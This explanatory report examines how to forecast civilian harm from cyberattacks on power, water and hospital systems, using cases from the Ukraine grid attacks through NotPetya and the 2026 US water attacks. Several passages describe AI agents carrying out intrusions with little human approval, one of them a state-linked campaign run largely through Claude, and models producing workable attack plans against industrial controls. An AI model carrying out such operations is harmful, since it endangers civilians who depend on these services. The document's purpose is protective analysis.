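# Forecasting civilian harm from autonomous cyber operations on power, water and hospital systems

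## What does a forecast of civilian harm from a cyber operation have to predict?

A forecast of civilian harm from a cyber operation is an estimate, made before the operation, of how many civilians it will hurt and how badly. A cyber operation uses computer code or network access to cause an effect in another party's systems. Governments, armed forces and criminals all carry them out. Many only copy files, but some delete data or disable machinery. Power grids, water utilities and hospitals depend on computers, so an operation that deletes their data or disables their machinery can injure or kill people who never use the computers that were attacked.

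In November 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross brought security specialists, military operators and lawyers to Geneva to discuss how dangerous cyber operations are. *The Potential Human Cost of Cyber Operations*, Gisel and Olejnik's record of the meeting, distinguishes operations meant to collect information from those meant to cause an effect, such as deleting data or damaging equipment. Both kinds can begin with the same steps, and an intruder who came to spy can turn to sabotage fairly easily. Defenders often cannot tell what the intruder wants until the damage begins.

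An autonomous cyber operation is one in which software chooses and carries out steps without a person approving each one. Such operations predate today's AI. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged a nuclear enrichment facility in Iran in 2010, contained rules for when to release its destructive code. AI agents go further because they plan. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model draws up a plan, picks a tool, acts, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Unlike Stuxnet, which could only follow prewritten rules, an agent may take a step that its operators never considered.

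Cyber operations vary in how autonomous they are. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of an intrusion campaign. According to IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think-tank analysis of that campaign, people still chose the targets, reviewed the agent's findings and approved further actions. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the software must select its own targets from a set that a state has authorised and act on them with no real-time human approval. The 2025 campaign would not meet that standard, but attacks a year later came closer. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described an operation that ran on its own.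 *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reported that three of five AI-agent attacks in Switzerland had targeted infrastructure operators and that two attacks had succeeded.

### From a failed computer to a death

Direct harm is harm that an attack causes immediately, such as damage to the system it targets. Indirect harm, which military lawyers also call reverberating effects, follows through later steps. A bomb on a power station can kill workers in the building and, days later, a patient across town whose hospital has run out of generator fuel. Cyber operations seldom harm people directly, though code can wreck machinery, as it did in Iran and at a German steel mill in 2014. When the target is a utility or a hospital network, people mostly come to harm because something they needed has stopped working.

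A cyber operation harms civilians in five steps. A computer system fails, a service stops, the stoppage lasts for some time, people go without what they need, and some of them fall ill, are injured or die. The sequence can end harmlessly at any point, and predicting each step takes a different kind of knowledge.

The first thing to predict is the computer failure. Engineers can test pumps until they break and work out how often they fail. Artillery officers use a figure called circular error probable, the radius within which half the shells land. Several of the experts in Geneva thought that nobody could calculate a comparable figure for a cyber weapon, because the effects of a mistake in the code become apparent only after release. Another expert answered that conventional weapons also go astray, through human error or bad weather. They do, but armies have fired enough shells to know how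 often. The role of chance is hard to estimate with malware. Gisel and Olejnik note that a routine software update may happen to disable code that an attacker has already planted, and that Stuxnet spread well past its target despite the limits its makers built in.

A service can sometimes continue after a computer fails. Staff may be able to run the equipment by hand, grids draw on several sources of power, and a hospital can start its generators or send patients to a neighbour. Because patients can be moved, one of the Geneva experts preferred to assess the risk to all the hospitals of a region together. Dependence between services, however, can spread the harm. *Strengthening the protection of civilian infrastructure in armed conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) gives the example of a damaged power plant, which can disrupt health care, transport and communications as well as household supply. A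 failure in one system that causes failures in others is called a cascading failure. The forecaster therefore has to know what backup each service has, which other services it depends on, and what state all of them were in before the attack, since generators in a city that has been at war for two years may already be worn out.

The length of the stoppage depends on the kind of damage. If technicians can reload the software, service may return quickly; if they must replace equipment, they have to wait for parts. Some of the Geneva experts saw this as an advantage of cyber operations, since a facility that an army disables instead of bombing may still be restarted. Fighting nearby slows any repair. A small error in the predicted duration can matter a great deal when backup power is limited. If a ward has fuel for eight hours and an outage forecast to last seven hours lasts nine, the forecaster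 will have failed to predict that the ward loses power for an hour.

The forecast must also predict exposure, meaning how many people cannot safely go without the service and whether the outage falls in mild weather, a heatwave or a hard frost. The number of customers without power is a poor guide to exposure, because most healthy adults can manage an evening without electricity. Some of it can be known in advance. *A Framework for Assessing Mortality and Morbidity After Large-Scale Disasters* (2020), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, gives the example of emPOWER, a programme through which the US health department uses public insurance records to map people who need electricity for their medical care. Officials used it during Hurricane Matthew in 2016 and the Los Angeles wildfires of 2017.

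The last link, from exposure to injury, can take days or years. After hurricanes, carbon monoxide poisoning from badly placed generators peaks within three days of landfall. Missed dialysis also causes harm within days. Infections spread later, in crowded shelters with poor sanitation, and researchers have found raised rates of heart attack months and even years after a disaster. Often no one observes whether exposure led to injury. When the Ukrainian mobile operator Kyivstar lost service during the war, millions of customers lost their phone connections. Pavlova, in an essay for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls it plausible that people died because they could not get online information that would have kept them out of danger. Confirming this would require evidence about particular people.

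Errors multiply along this path because the estimate is roughly a product of five quantities: the chance that the operation works, the chance that the service then stops, the number of people who lose it, the share of them who cannot do without it, and the risk of death for each of those people over an outage of the expected length. If a forecaster knew each quantity to within a factor of two, for example, and every error ran the full factor in the same direction, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the spread would shrink to a factor of about 2^√5, or a little under five, in either direction. Assuming independence is optimistic, though. A frost slows the repair crews, leaves more people in need of heating and makes each hour without it more dangerous, so a forecaster who fails to foresee the frost gets several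 quantities wrong in the same direction. Missing a link entirely is worse. If nobody has realised that the ambulance service relies on the same cloud provider as the target, the estimate includes none of the harm from disrupting that service.

### Harm that is not death

Most people harmed by an outage will survive it. Figueiredo lists lost schooling, displacement, psychological harm and damage to the social fabric that may span generations among the results of damage to infrastructure in war. There is little evidence about cyber operations in particular. Kulyk, Kickbusch and Mayer interviewed five people about how Russian cyber operations had affected Ukrainian civilians since the full-scale invasion of 2022, and heard about missing information, loss of essential services, physical harm, anxiety and loss of trust in the government. Five interviews are enough to show that these kinds of harm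 occur, but too few to show how common they are.

Illness is harder to define than death and researchers have studied it less, but for some purposes it is more useful to predict. Up to half of the evacuees who sought shelter in the Houston Astrodome and Red Cross facilities after Hurricane Katrina had no access to their prescription medicines. An emergency manager who foresees such a shortage can send medicines. The National Academies point out that injuries and disease use much of a health system's capacity, so a hospital may find a forecast of illness more useful than a forecast of deaths. These harms can't easily be converted into one another, so a forecaster has to predict each separately or leave most of them out.

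### Excess deaths and the counterfactual

Saying that a blackout killed someone implies that the person would have lived without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so investigators infer it by examining deaths individually or by comparing death totals.

In an individual count, a doctor or coroner judges whether each death would have happened without the disaster. The National Academies call a death direct if the force of the disaster caused it, as when someone drowns in a flood, and indirect if it came from the conditions the disaster created, as when a patient cannot reach dialysis. They call a death partially attributable if the disaster more likely than not played a part but no one can prove it, as when a person with known heart disease has a fatal heart attack in a shelter. Individual counts are quick and give causes of death. They also tend to be too low, because when someone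 dies of a heart attack in an unheated flat, the death certificate records the heart attack and not the lack of heating.

The statistical method ignores individual causes. Excess deaths are the deaths observed in a period minus the number expected without the event:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

If a region normally records 500 deaths in the first week of February and records 560 in a week with a blackout, the excess is 60. That figure includes deaths from heart attacks that no coroner linked to the blackout. It does not show who the 60 people were, or which of them would have lived for years and which would have died a few days later anyway. Chance can move a weekly total of 500 by about 40 in either direction, so a blackout that killed ten people would not be detectable in the total, and only a case-by-case inquiry could find those deaths.

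The estimate depends on the number of deaths expected under normal conditions, which the analyst has to model. Seasons, population movements and the length of the period all change this number. A period that is too short misses delayed deaths, but predictions of normal mortality become less reliable over longer periods.

Estimates of deaths from Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, varied widely with the method used. The government's toll stood at 64. Santos-Lozada and Howard used monthly death records from 2010 onwards, counted only deaths above the upper end of the normal range, and estimated 1,139 excess deaths. Kishore and colleagues distrusted the records, so they surveyed 3,299 households and compared the death rate they found with the official rate for the same dates in 2016. They estimated 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 793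 to 8,498. The interval is so wide because each death reported in the survey represented several hundred on the island. The National Academies say this disagreement was a major reason they convened their committee.

War makes the baseline even harder to estimate, because a cyber operation has to be compared with the same war without it, including the same shelling and shortages. Two household surveys in Iraq after the 2003 invasion compared death rates before and after it in a fairly simple way. They estimated about 655,000 and over a million deaths, far more than other sources, and drew heavy criticism of their methods.

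### Before the event and after it

All of these estimates came after the event, when the analysts knew where it had happened and how long it had lasted. They had to estimate only what would have happened without it. A forecaster has to predict what will happen both with and without the operation, including the weather and how the defenders respond.

Forecasters in other fields make up for this with a long record of past cases. For cyber operations against infrastructure, that record barely existed in 2018, when one of the Geneva experts said there were too few comparable successful attacks to build statistical models. More attacks have happened since, but the data on their consequences are still poor. Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) attributes this to unnoticed failures, indirect costs that are hard to trace, and victims who do not report. The CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva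 organisation that studies the human effects of cyberattacks, has found no standardised method for assessing the harm. Researchers differed over Hurricane Maria even after the fact, so a forecaster of cyber harm who turned out to be right might have trouble proving it.

A forecast of civilian harm can be conditional or unconditional. A conditional forecast estimates the harm from a given outage, such as how many people will need hospital care if a city loses power for three days in January, and records of past storms and blackouts can inform it. An unconditional forecast estimates the harm from the operation itself, so it must also account for uncertainty about the code, the network and the repair.

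The planners of an operation have to forecast all of its effects. They know their own tool but usually have an incomplete picture of the network it will enter, and know even less about the hospitals and households that depend on that network. They need a forecast before they act, including a sense of how bad the worst plausible case is, because the rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Unlike the other users of forecasts, they can also call the operation off.

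Defenders and emergency services are in nearly the reverse position. They know, or can find out, how much fuel the hospital has and who in the district uses a ventilator, but not who will attack or when. Much of their work hardly depends on knowing this, since a ventilator stops in the same way whether a storm or malware has cut the power. They can therefore prepare using conditional forecasts alone, and a rough forecast within hours is more useful to them than an accurate one next year.

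After the operation, a court or investigator asks what harm it caused and what harm the planner could have expected at the time. On the first question, an estimate of excess deaths can show that people died as a result without showing which people, so a case about one victim needs evidence about that victim. The National Academies also warn that expecting a single toll leaves death counts open to manipulation, and the parties to a war have an incentive to pick the figure that suits them. On the second question, hindsight tends to distort judgments of what the planner could have expected. Figueiredo argues that what counts as foreseeable changes with technology and past experience, so that each well-documented outage makes it harder for later planners to claim that they could not have expected the harm.

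## What have cyberattacks on power, heating and water done to civilians?

No investigator has publicly attributed a death to a cyberattack on a power grid, heating network or water utility. Such attacks have cut off service to civilians only a few times, beginning in Ukraine in December 2015, and the outages whose length is known lasted between about an hour and two days. A forecaster who relies on past cases has to start with these outages and ask why they were so mild.

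### Ukraine's power grid

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to parts of the networks of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. The first published count, 80,000 customers, covered only one of the companies. American investigators who travelled to Ukraine put the total at about 225,000. A customer is a metered connection, usually a household, so the number of people without power was larger. The outages lasted one to six hours, until crews drove to the substations and switched the supply back on by hand.

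The distributors' control systems took much longer to recover. Two months later the American team found the companies still working under constraints, so a winter storm in those weeks would have hit a weakened grid. Neither the American nor the Ukrainian investigators reported a death or an injury, but their job was to explain the intrusion, and they did not examine hospital or death records. People directed this attack throughout, and there is no sign that they used AI.

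Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, attackers shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv. Ukrenergo, the state company that runs Ukraine's high-voltage grid, estimated the loss at about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the capital's consumption at that hour. It did not publish the number of customers affected. Its engineers switched to manual control, began restoring power within half an hour and finished after an hour and a quarter. Again, no one reported injuries. The attackers had automated more of the work than in 2015, but their program, like Stuxnet, followed steps written in advance and did not use AI.

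The attackers may have wanted much more than a short blackout. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had meant to cause physical damage that would take weeks or months to repair, but that mistakes in their code prevented it. If he is right, this was one of the most dangerous attempts, even though it caused the mildest of Ukraine's blackouts.

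In April 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian officials said they had stopped a cyberattack on high-voltage substations before it took effect, and that it would have cut power to about two million people. An earlier government document, obtained by MIT Technology Review, described nine substations being temporarily switched off. Officials called that account preliminary and mistaken.

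A cyberattack on 10 October 2022 did cause a power outage. Mandiant, which investigated it, published its findings a year later without giving the location, the number of customers affected, the length of the outage or how power was restored. Russia fired dozens of missiles at Ukrainian cities and power facilities the same day, so even a researcher with complete death records would struggle to separate the harm done by the cyberattack from that done by the missiles. The investigators of the two 2022 attacks reported no use of AI.

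### Heating in Lviv and in Poland

The longest Ukrainian outage of known length came in January 2024, when more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv lost heating and hot water for almost two days in below-freezing weather. Dragos described the case that July, drawing on information from Ukraine's security service. It did not report any use of AI and gave no figures for illness. No one has published how many of the residents were old, sick or newborn, which is what a forecaster would most want to know.

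On 29 December 2025, during a spell of low temperatures and snowstorms, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating. At the heat plant, security software blocked the destructive code and the heating stayed on. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, published its account of the attack a month later and judged that losing all the farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

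This is the earliest of these attacks in which investigators suspected that AI was used. CERT Polska thought a language model had probably written part of the code used against the manufacturing company. Even if it did, helping to write a program before an attack is very different from choosing the steps during one, as an autonomous agent would.

### American water and a British power plant

On 26 and 27 July 2026, someone attacked control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to a state statement quoted in City of Minnetonka's *Minnetonka utilities not impacted by cyberattack* (2026). Within days, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had reports from at least seven states. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding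 among the effects. Loss of pressure is a health risk because it can let untreated ground water seep into pipes. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), reported boil-water notices and utilities that had to run their plants by hand for a sustained period. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA later counted more than 100 water systems targeted in July, in at least 12 states, none with significant disruption.

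What happened in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, was typical of places where a plant stopped. An operator arrived on Monday morning to find the treatment plant's pump not working (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The town asked residents to save water and drew on a storage tank while workers spent a couple of hours taking manual control of the pump. In Maple Plain, nearer Minneapolis, staff kept the water running, but the mayor still declared a local emergency, partly to get outside help faster (City of Maple Plain, 2026).

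The largest utility to describe an outage, in Clayton County, Georgia, serves more than 250,000 people. Its pumps failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, and some customers had low pressure or no water. According to WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*, crews restored the pressure by about 4 a.m., and the utility lifted its boil-water notice the next day, after tests. It has not said how many customers lost water. A week later, it said only that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to" the failure. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) could not get state or federal officials to confirm that anyone had attacked a Georgia utility, though CISA later named Georgia among the affected states.

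The public health reports were reassuring. Michigan's state police told ABC News that local operators had dealt with the problems and that there were no known effects of concern to public health (*At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say*, 2026). Minnesota's health department knew of no town that had asked residents to change how they used their drinking water, according to FOX 9's *More than 30 Minnesota water systems targeted in cyberattack*, but Braham had asked its residents to use less of it. The department may have meant only requests to boil or avoid the water, but the mismatch shows that official summaries can easily omit small hardships.

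In the same month, attackers shut down a small British power plant for four days, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The shutdown lasted longer than any outage caused by a cyberattack in Ukraine, including the one in Lviv, but no household is known to have lost electricity, because the rest of the grid covered the loss. Officials and security companies suspected Iran, then at war with the United States, of both the British and the American attacks. By late August, the US government had not formally blamed anyone for the attacks on American water systems.

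It is not known whether the July attackers used AI. On 19 August the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, and its partners warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) connected that warning with the water attacks, but the warning concerned a different make of controller from the one in the FBI's July cases, and the NSA described reconnaissance and preparation, not outages. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reported the FBI's December 2026 warning about AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, which also concerned breaches and stolen data rather than outages. Among the attacks described here, AI use is suspected in one piece of code in the Polish case, possible in the American and British cases, and absent or unreported in the rest.

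### Resilience and luck

Most of these outages were short because workers could operate the equipment by hand. The FBI and EPA found that the damage to each American utility depended partly on whether staff could run it manually and partly on what the affected equipment did. Stored water gave Braham's workers time to respond, as a generator does for a hospital. Recovery is slower where there are fewer backups. In December 2023, an attack on a small private water scheme in County Mayo, Ireland, left about 180 households without water for two days.

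Some of this resilience was unplanned. Ukraine's distributors could send crews out in 2015 because their network was old enough to have hand-operated switches and staff used to operating them. Analysts of the attack remarked at the time that a more modern, automated grid might have taken longer to recover. A utility that automates its plant and cuts night staff to save money may lose the ability to run it by hand, which kept the harm small in these cases.

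Utilities also get practice from ordinary breakdowns. Ten days before the Clayton County failure, a power cut at a single pumping station, not caused by an attack, put 47,800 customers south of Atlanta under a boil-water notice, according to the City of Atlanta Department of Watershed Management (2026). Operators deal with storms, worn-out parts and squirrels that chew through wires, so when a cyberattack stops a pump for three hours, they have seen stopped pumps before. In WSB-TV's *Water supply under attack by cybercriminals* (2026), Clayton County's spokesperson said that manipulation of such equipment could be really dangerous, but that her staff had quickly noticed the pumps were down.

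Other reasons the harm was limited had nothing to do with the defenders. December 2015 was unusually warm across much of Europe. The Kyiv blackout of 2016 began around midnight, when most people were at home in bed, and the Clayton County pumps failed at an hour when few customers wanted water. If Slowik's reading of the 2016 attack is correct, the grid escaped long-term damage because the attackers were incompetent. At the Polish heat plant, by contrast, a defence worked as intended, as one did in April 2022 if the officials' account is right. Even then some luck was involved, because the defenders had to notice the intruders in time.

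Lviv is the hardest to classify. Apartment blocks lose heat slowly, and people whose electricity still works can run a heater or a kettle. The heating company provides neither of these protections. If the power had also been off during those two days, as it often has been in Ukrainian cities during the war, residents would have had far fewer ways to keep warm.

### What a planner could have known

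A planner could have known a good deal about civilians' exposure. The approximate number of households a distributor serves is public, and a weather forecast two days ahead is fairly reliable. Anyone planning to cut heating to 600 apartment buildings in January can foresee that old people will be cold. The planner of the 2015 attack could also have guessed that crews would restore an old network by hand, but could hardly have guessed whether they would need one hour or six.

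The first link, whether the operation would work, was much harder to foresee. In 2016, in April 2022 and in Poland, the attackers apparently achieved far less than they had intended. A forecast that assumed success would have predicted that hundreds of thousands of people or more would lose heating or power, when the true figure was small or zero. Such forecasts would have overestimated the harm in all three cases, but the errors come from ignorance of the target and of the attackers' own code, which can also lead a forecast to underestimate harm.

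In April 2026, US agencies including the EPA warned of attacks by Iran-affiliated hackers that had caused operational disruption and financial loss. Whoever was behind the July wave of attacks on American water systems could therefore have known that some utilities would lose service. But they could not plausibly have known, for each of more than 100 systems, whether the tank was full, who was on call that night, or how long a hospital in the district could manage on its own supply. An attacker who chooses targets because they are easy to reach, and strikes them all in a few days, cannot estimate the harm case by case. Such an attacker would also learn little from the result, because the cause can be in doubt even afterwards, as it was in Clayton County.

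### Do few deaths so far mean low risk?

Some evidence supports the view that these attacks are a nuisance and not a danger to life. Russia's military hackers have had strong motives, years to practice and a war in which they had little reason to hold back, yet the blackouts they are known to have caused lasted hours. Missiles have done far more damage to Ukraine's grid. The easy recoveries in Minnesota are also evidence that a stopped pump does not usually become a health emergency.

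The number of cases is small, however, and it is possible to work out how little a small number proves. Suppose that each outage has a probability *p* of killing at least one person, and that outages are independent. The chance that *n* of them all pass without a death is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *n* outages have caused no deaths and *n* is large, the highest chance of a fatal outage, *p*, that leaves at least a 5 percent probability of that record is about 3/*n*. For ten outages the exact figure is 26 percent, so ten outages without a death are compatible with one outage in four being fatal. A hundred would lower the limit to about 3 percent, but the hundred American water systems do not count as a hundred cases. Most never lost service, and the attacks came in one month and were much alike, so they are weak evidence about a different attack in a different season.

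It is also not certain that nobody died. Two or three extra deaths in a blackout of a few hours would not show up in death totals, and for most of these attacks nobody has published an inquiry into individual deaths. The evidence does exclude a large toll, because dozens of deaths in one evening would have been noticed.

A third difficulty is that deaths are probably not proportional to the number of attacks. If 99 of 100 outages are short and kill nobody, and one lasts a week in midwinter and kills 200 people, the average is two deaths per outage. An observer who has seen only the first fifty has an even chance of having seen no deaths, and would then estimate the average at zero. None of the attacks described here cut off households for a week in cold weather, so evidence on outages of that length has to come from storms and grid failures, in which people have died.

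Past cases also reflect attackers' choices. According to McLaughlin, the July 2026 attackers targeted the least protected water systems, and US officials have warned for years that a Chinese-linked group, Volt Typhoon, keeps hidden access to American infrastructure for possible use in a conflict. Unused access causes no outages, so it isn't counted in past harm. A spokesperson for emergency services in California, which escaped the July wave of attacks, told McLaughlin that this "should not create a false sense of security" and that federal cuts had weakened the support utilities rely on.

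AI makes past attacks an even weaker guide to the future. Security specialists told Sabin in August that it reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs to understand specialised equipment. In October Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported that three of ten models tested by the security company Frenos produced workable plans against industrial systems in about 90 percent of attempts. These were only plans, and the attacks of 2016 and 2025 show how much can go wrong between a plan and an outage. But if more attackers can strike more places at once, manual operation, the defence that worked best in these cases, will be harder to sustain, because a utility's few operators can work pumps by hand for only so long and neighbouring utilities may have no staff to lend.

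## What harm did NotPetya do beyond its target, and could it have been foreseen?

American prosecutors say that the Russian military unit that cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 also launched the NotPetya attack on 27 June 2017. The earlier attacks disabled only the companies the unit had chosen, but NotPetya also disabled computers at a hospital network in Pennsylvania, a Danish shipping company and one of the world's largest vaccine makers. Researchers gave the code that name because they had at first mistaken it for Petya, an older ransomware program. Ransomware is malicious software that makes data or systems unusable until the victim pays. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, for $300, but paying was useless because the attackers had no way to restore the files.

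### From one software supplier to 65 countries

NotPetya entered through Linkos Group, a small family firm in Kyiv whose accounting program Ukrainian businesses use to file their taxes. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), charges six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Prosecutors allege that the officers took over the program's update system and used it for a little over three hours to deliver NotPetya to Linkos's customers. From there the code spread by itself into connected networks, following fixed instructions and without AI.

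The American and British governments had already blamed Russia in February 2018 (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*). The charges against the six officers have not been proven in court.

Andy Greenberg, a journalist whose book *Sandworm* follows the unit, described that day in Ukraine to Rhysider, who hosts a podcast about hacking. About 90 percent of the computers at Oschadbank, a large bank, stopped working. An administrator at the health ministry took its network offline early, which probably spared it serious damage. On his way home, the administrator found that the metro no longer accepted cards and that one cash machine after another was out of service. By the end of the day he was wondering whether he had enough cash to buy food for a week, and other people were asking whether they had the medicines they needed.

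Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk, FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express and the drug maker Merck, lost the use of their computers within hours. The attack also hit Russian companies, among them the state oil company Rosneft. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* puts the number of affected countries at 65.

### Patients in Pennsylvania

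Heritage Valley Health System ran two hospitals, 60 doctors' offices and 18 smaller sites near Pittsburgh. According to the U.S. indictment of six Russian GRU officers, NotPetya reached it at 7:23 a.m. on 27 June through a connection to another organisation's infected network. Staff lost access to patient lists, medical histories and earlier laboratory results, and had to repeat tests before operations. The systems for cardiology, radiology, nuclear medicine and surgery were unavailable for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month. The U.S. Department of Justice called the disruption a threat to public health and safety in its announcement of the charges, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020).

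Heritage Valley gave a calmer account. According to CBS News' *Heritage Valley Health System Targeted In Global Cyber Attack*, it told reporters on the first evening that it was using procedures that did not depend on computers, though it had postponed some operations. On 30 June, Heritage Valley Health System (2017) listed everything as open except laboratory and imaging services at its satellite sites, and on 3 July it announced that it had restored all services. The prosecutors' longer timetable does not contradict this, because a hospital can treat patients before its computers work again.

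Campus Safety's *Russia’s 2017 Cyberattack on Ukraine Seriously Impacted U.S. Hospitals* (2019), which draws on Greenberg's book, reports that Heritage Valley turned new patients away for three days, but Heritage Valley was telling patients at the time that they could still have laboratory work done at its two hospitals. Both accounts can be true if the hospitals turned away only some people. Neither account gives the number of people who went elsewhere or how long they waited for care, which would matter more to an estimate of harm than the number of computers lost.

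A second American hospital, Princeton Community Hospital, had to rebuild its whole information system, but the head of its laboratory told Aller and Weiner that the lab had kept running every type of test.

### A supplier that hospitals depended on

NotPetya affected far more hospitals through Nuance, an American company that transcribed doctors' dictated notes into patients' records. Hundreds of hospitals and thousands of clinics used the service. One customer was Sutter Health, a large hospital network whose own servers the code never reached. Within 24 hours Sutter had a backlog of 1.4 million changes to patients' records, according to Dworetzky (2019), who summarises an excerpt from Greenberg's book.

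The transcription service gave doctors no sign that it had stopped, so they went on dictating, and prescription changes and final approvals for operations did not appear in the records. A hidden failure like this may be more dangerous than a visible one. Staff can switch to paper if they know their computers are down, but they may give the wrong dose if they trust an out-of-date record. Sutter said it had traced all its urgent cases in time to prevent injury. Another hospital, which Campus Safety does not name, had close calls because children's records were incomplete. According to *Nuance*, a report in Becker's Hospital Review, the company advised doctors on 28 June to stop using the transcription service and a service that reported critical test results.

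Hospitals recovered at very different speeds. Michigan Medicine quickly gave all its clinicians speech-recognition software (University of Michigan, *Teams respond swiftly to malware attack on vendor*, 2017). Sutter took two weeks to move to one of Nuance's competitors. Three weeks after the attack, hospitals in Boston and Pittsburgh still had no service, and some doctors had gone back to pen and paper (Bloomberg, 2017). Nuance took nearly two months to fully restore service for all its healthcare customers (Chief Healthcare Executive).

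### Vaccines

NotPetya also temporarily stopped production at Merck, which makes Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Merck borrowed doses from a paediatric stockpile held by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to Fox Business' *Merck Swings to Loss as Cyberattack Hurts Sales*, it did so partly because of the shutdown and partly because demand was higher than it had expected. The stockpile served as a reserve, much as Braham's water tank did in 2026. The loan left that reserve smaller until Merck replaced the doses, so less would have been available if another interruption had followed.

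Members of Congress also asked whether the attack explained a shortage of Merck's hepatitis B vaccine. Merck attributed the shortage to demand, and the CDC said another manufacturer had adequate supplies, according to a 2017 article reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list. It remained unclear whether the attack contributed to the shortage.

For patients, these accounts document postponed operations, repeated tests, missing notes and close calls. The American prosecutors named no patient who died or was injured, though they had good reason to. This is some evidence that they knew of no such patient, but only weak evidence that there were none, because postponing an operation can harm a patient months later, when nobody connects the harm with a computer failure.

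### How analysts counted the money

Most accounts repeat a figure of $10 billion in damage worldwide, which The Loop's *Surprising stats: the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* calls the official US government estimate. Greenberg's book, as quoted by Dworetzky, lists losses of $870 million at Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at Maersk alongside that total. These add up to less than $1.6 billion, so most of the total must come from losses the passage does not itemise. Figures for single companies also vary. One count puts Merck's loss at $670 million for 2017 alone, and another, based on its insurance policies, puts it at nearly $2 billion.

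The White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", as quoted in Defense Daily's *White House Blames Russian Military For NotPetya Global Cyber Attack* (2018). But The Loop's figures, adjusted to 2023 prices, put NotPetya's cost at $11.9 billion, below the average of $14.8 billion for large cyber events over 25 years. They put two earlier outbreaks at more than $65 billion each. Many of the older estimates come from press reports that do not explain their method, so this ranking is also uncertain.

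Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, explained their method in full. They searched company filings and thousands of newspaper articles and found eight listed firms with usable data, which had reported $1.8 billion in costs between them. They then asked what had happened to 233 firms that bought from those eight. Because the customers' profits might have changed in 2017 anyway, the economists compared them with similar firms, in the same country and industry and of about the same size, that did not buy from the eight:

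effect = (change in customers' profits) − (change in similar firms' profits)

The second term estimates the profits that the customers would have made without the attack. Relative to similar firms, the customers' operating profit fell by 1.3 percent of their assets, a quarter of the median firm's profit, though the fall could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.5 percent of assets. The economists conservatively put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the eight firms had lost. They found measurable losses only among customers with fewer than five suppliers in the same industry, and found that the damage did not reach the customers' own customers.

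The two sums, $1.8 billion and $7.3 billion, add up to $9.1 billion. This is close to the $10 billion figure but does not confirm it, because Crosignani and colleagues left out firms in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies and hospitals, which their databases did not cover.

### Why nobody counted deaths in the same way

NotPetya's financial losses are better documented than its effects on patients. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose events that seriously affect their business, and insurers want proof before they pay. Greenberg told Rhysider that the best-known victims were those that had to declare their damage to shareholders, and that the full list of victims may never be known. A hospital run as a charity has no shareholders to inform. Heritage Valley's $2 million bill is public, but finding out how the week without its systems affected patients would require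 their medical files.

Financial losses are also easier to add up than harm to patients. An economist can put a late parcel and a missed vaccine sale in one total because both reduce somebody's income, but a postponed operation and a missing prescription change have no common unit unless someone follows the patients and records who got worse or died.

In principle, researchers could compare patients at hospitals that lost a service with patients at hospitals that did not, much as Crosignani and colleagues compared firms. At one or two hospitals, as in a short blackout, chance variation would hide a few extra deaths, and even a large group of hospitals would reveal only a sizeable effect. If an outage affected 300 hospitals that normally had ten deaths a week each, the usual weekly total would be 3,000 and chance could move it by about 110. The outage would therefore have to raise deaths by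 nearly 4 percent in a single week to stand out. A longer study could detect a smaller effect, but only if researchers knew which hospitals had used the service and how quickly each had replaced it.

### What the attackers could have known

The attackers could have known who would receive the code first. According to the indictment, they had been collecting tax numbers since April 2017 from organisations that used the accounting program, and could look up the names. Such a list would have included banks and other organisations that civilians rely on, and probably the local offices of foreign companies.

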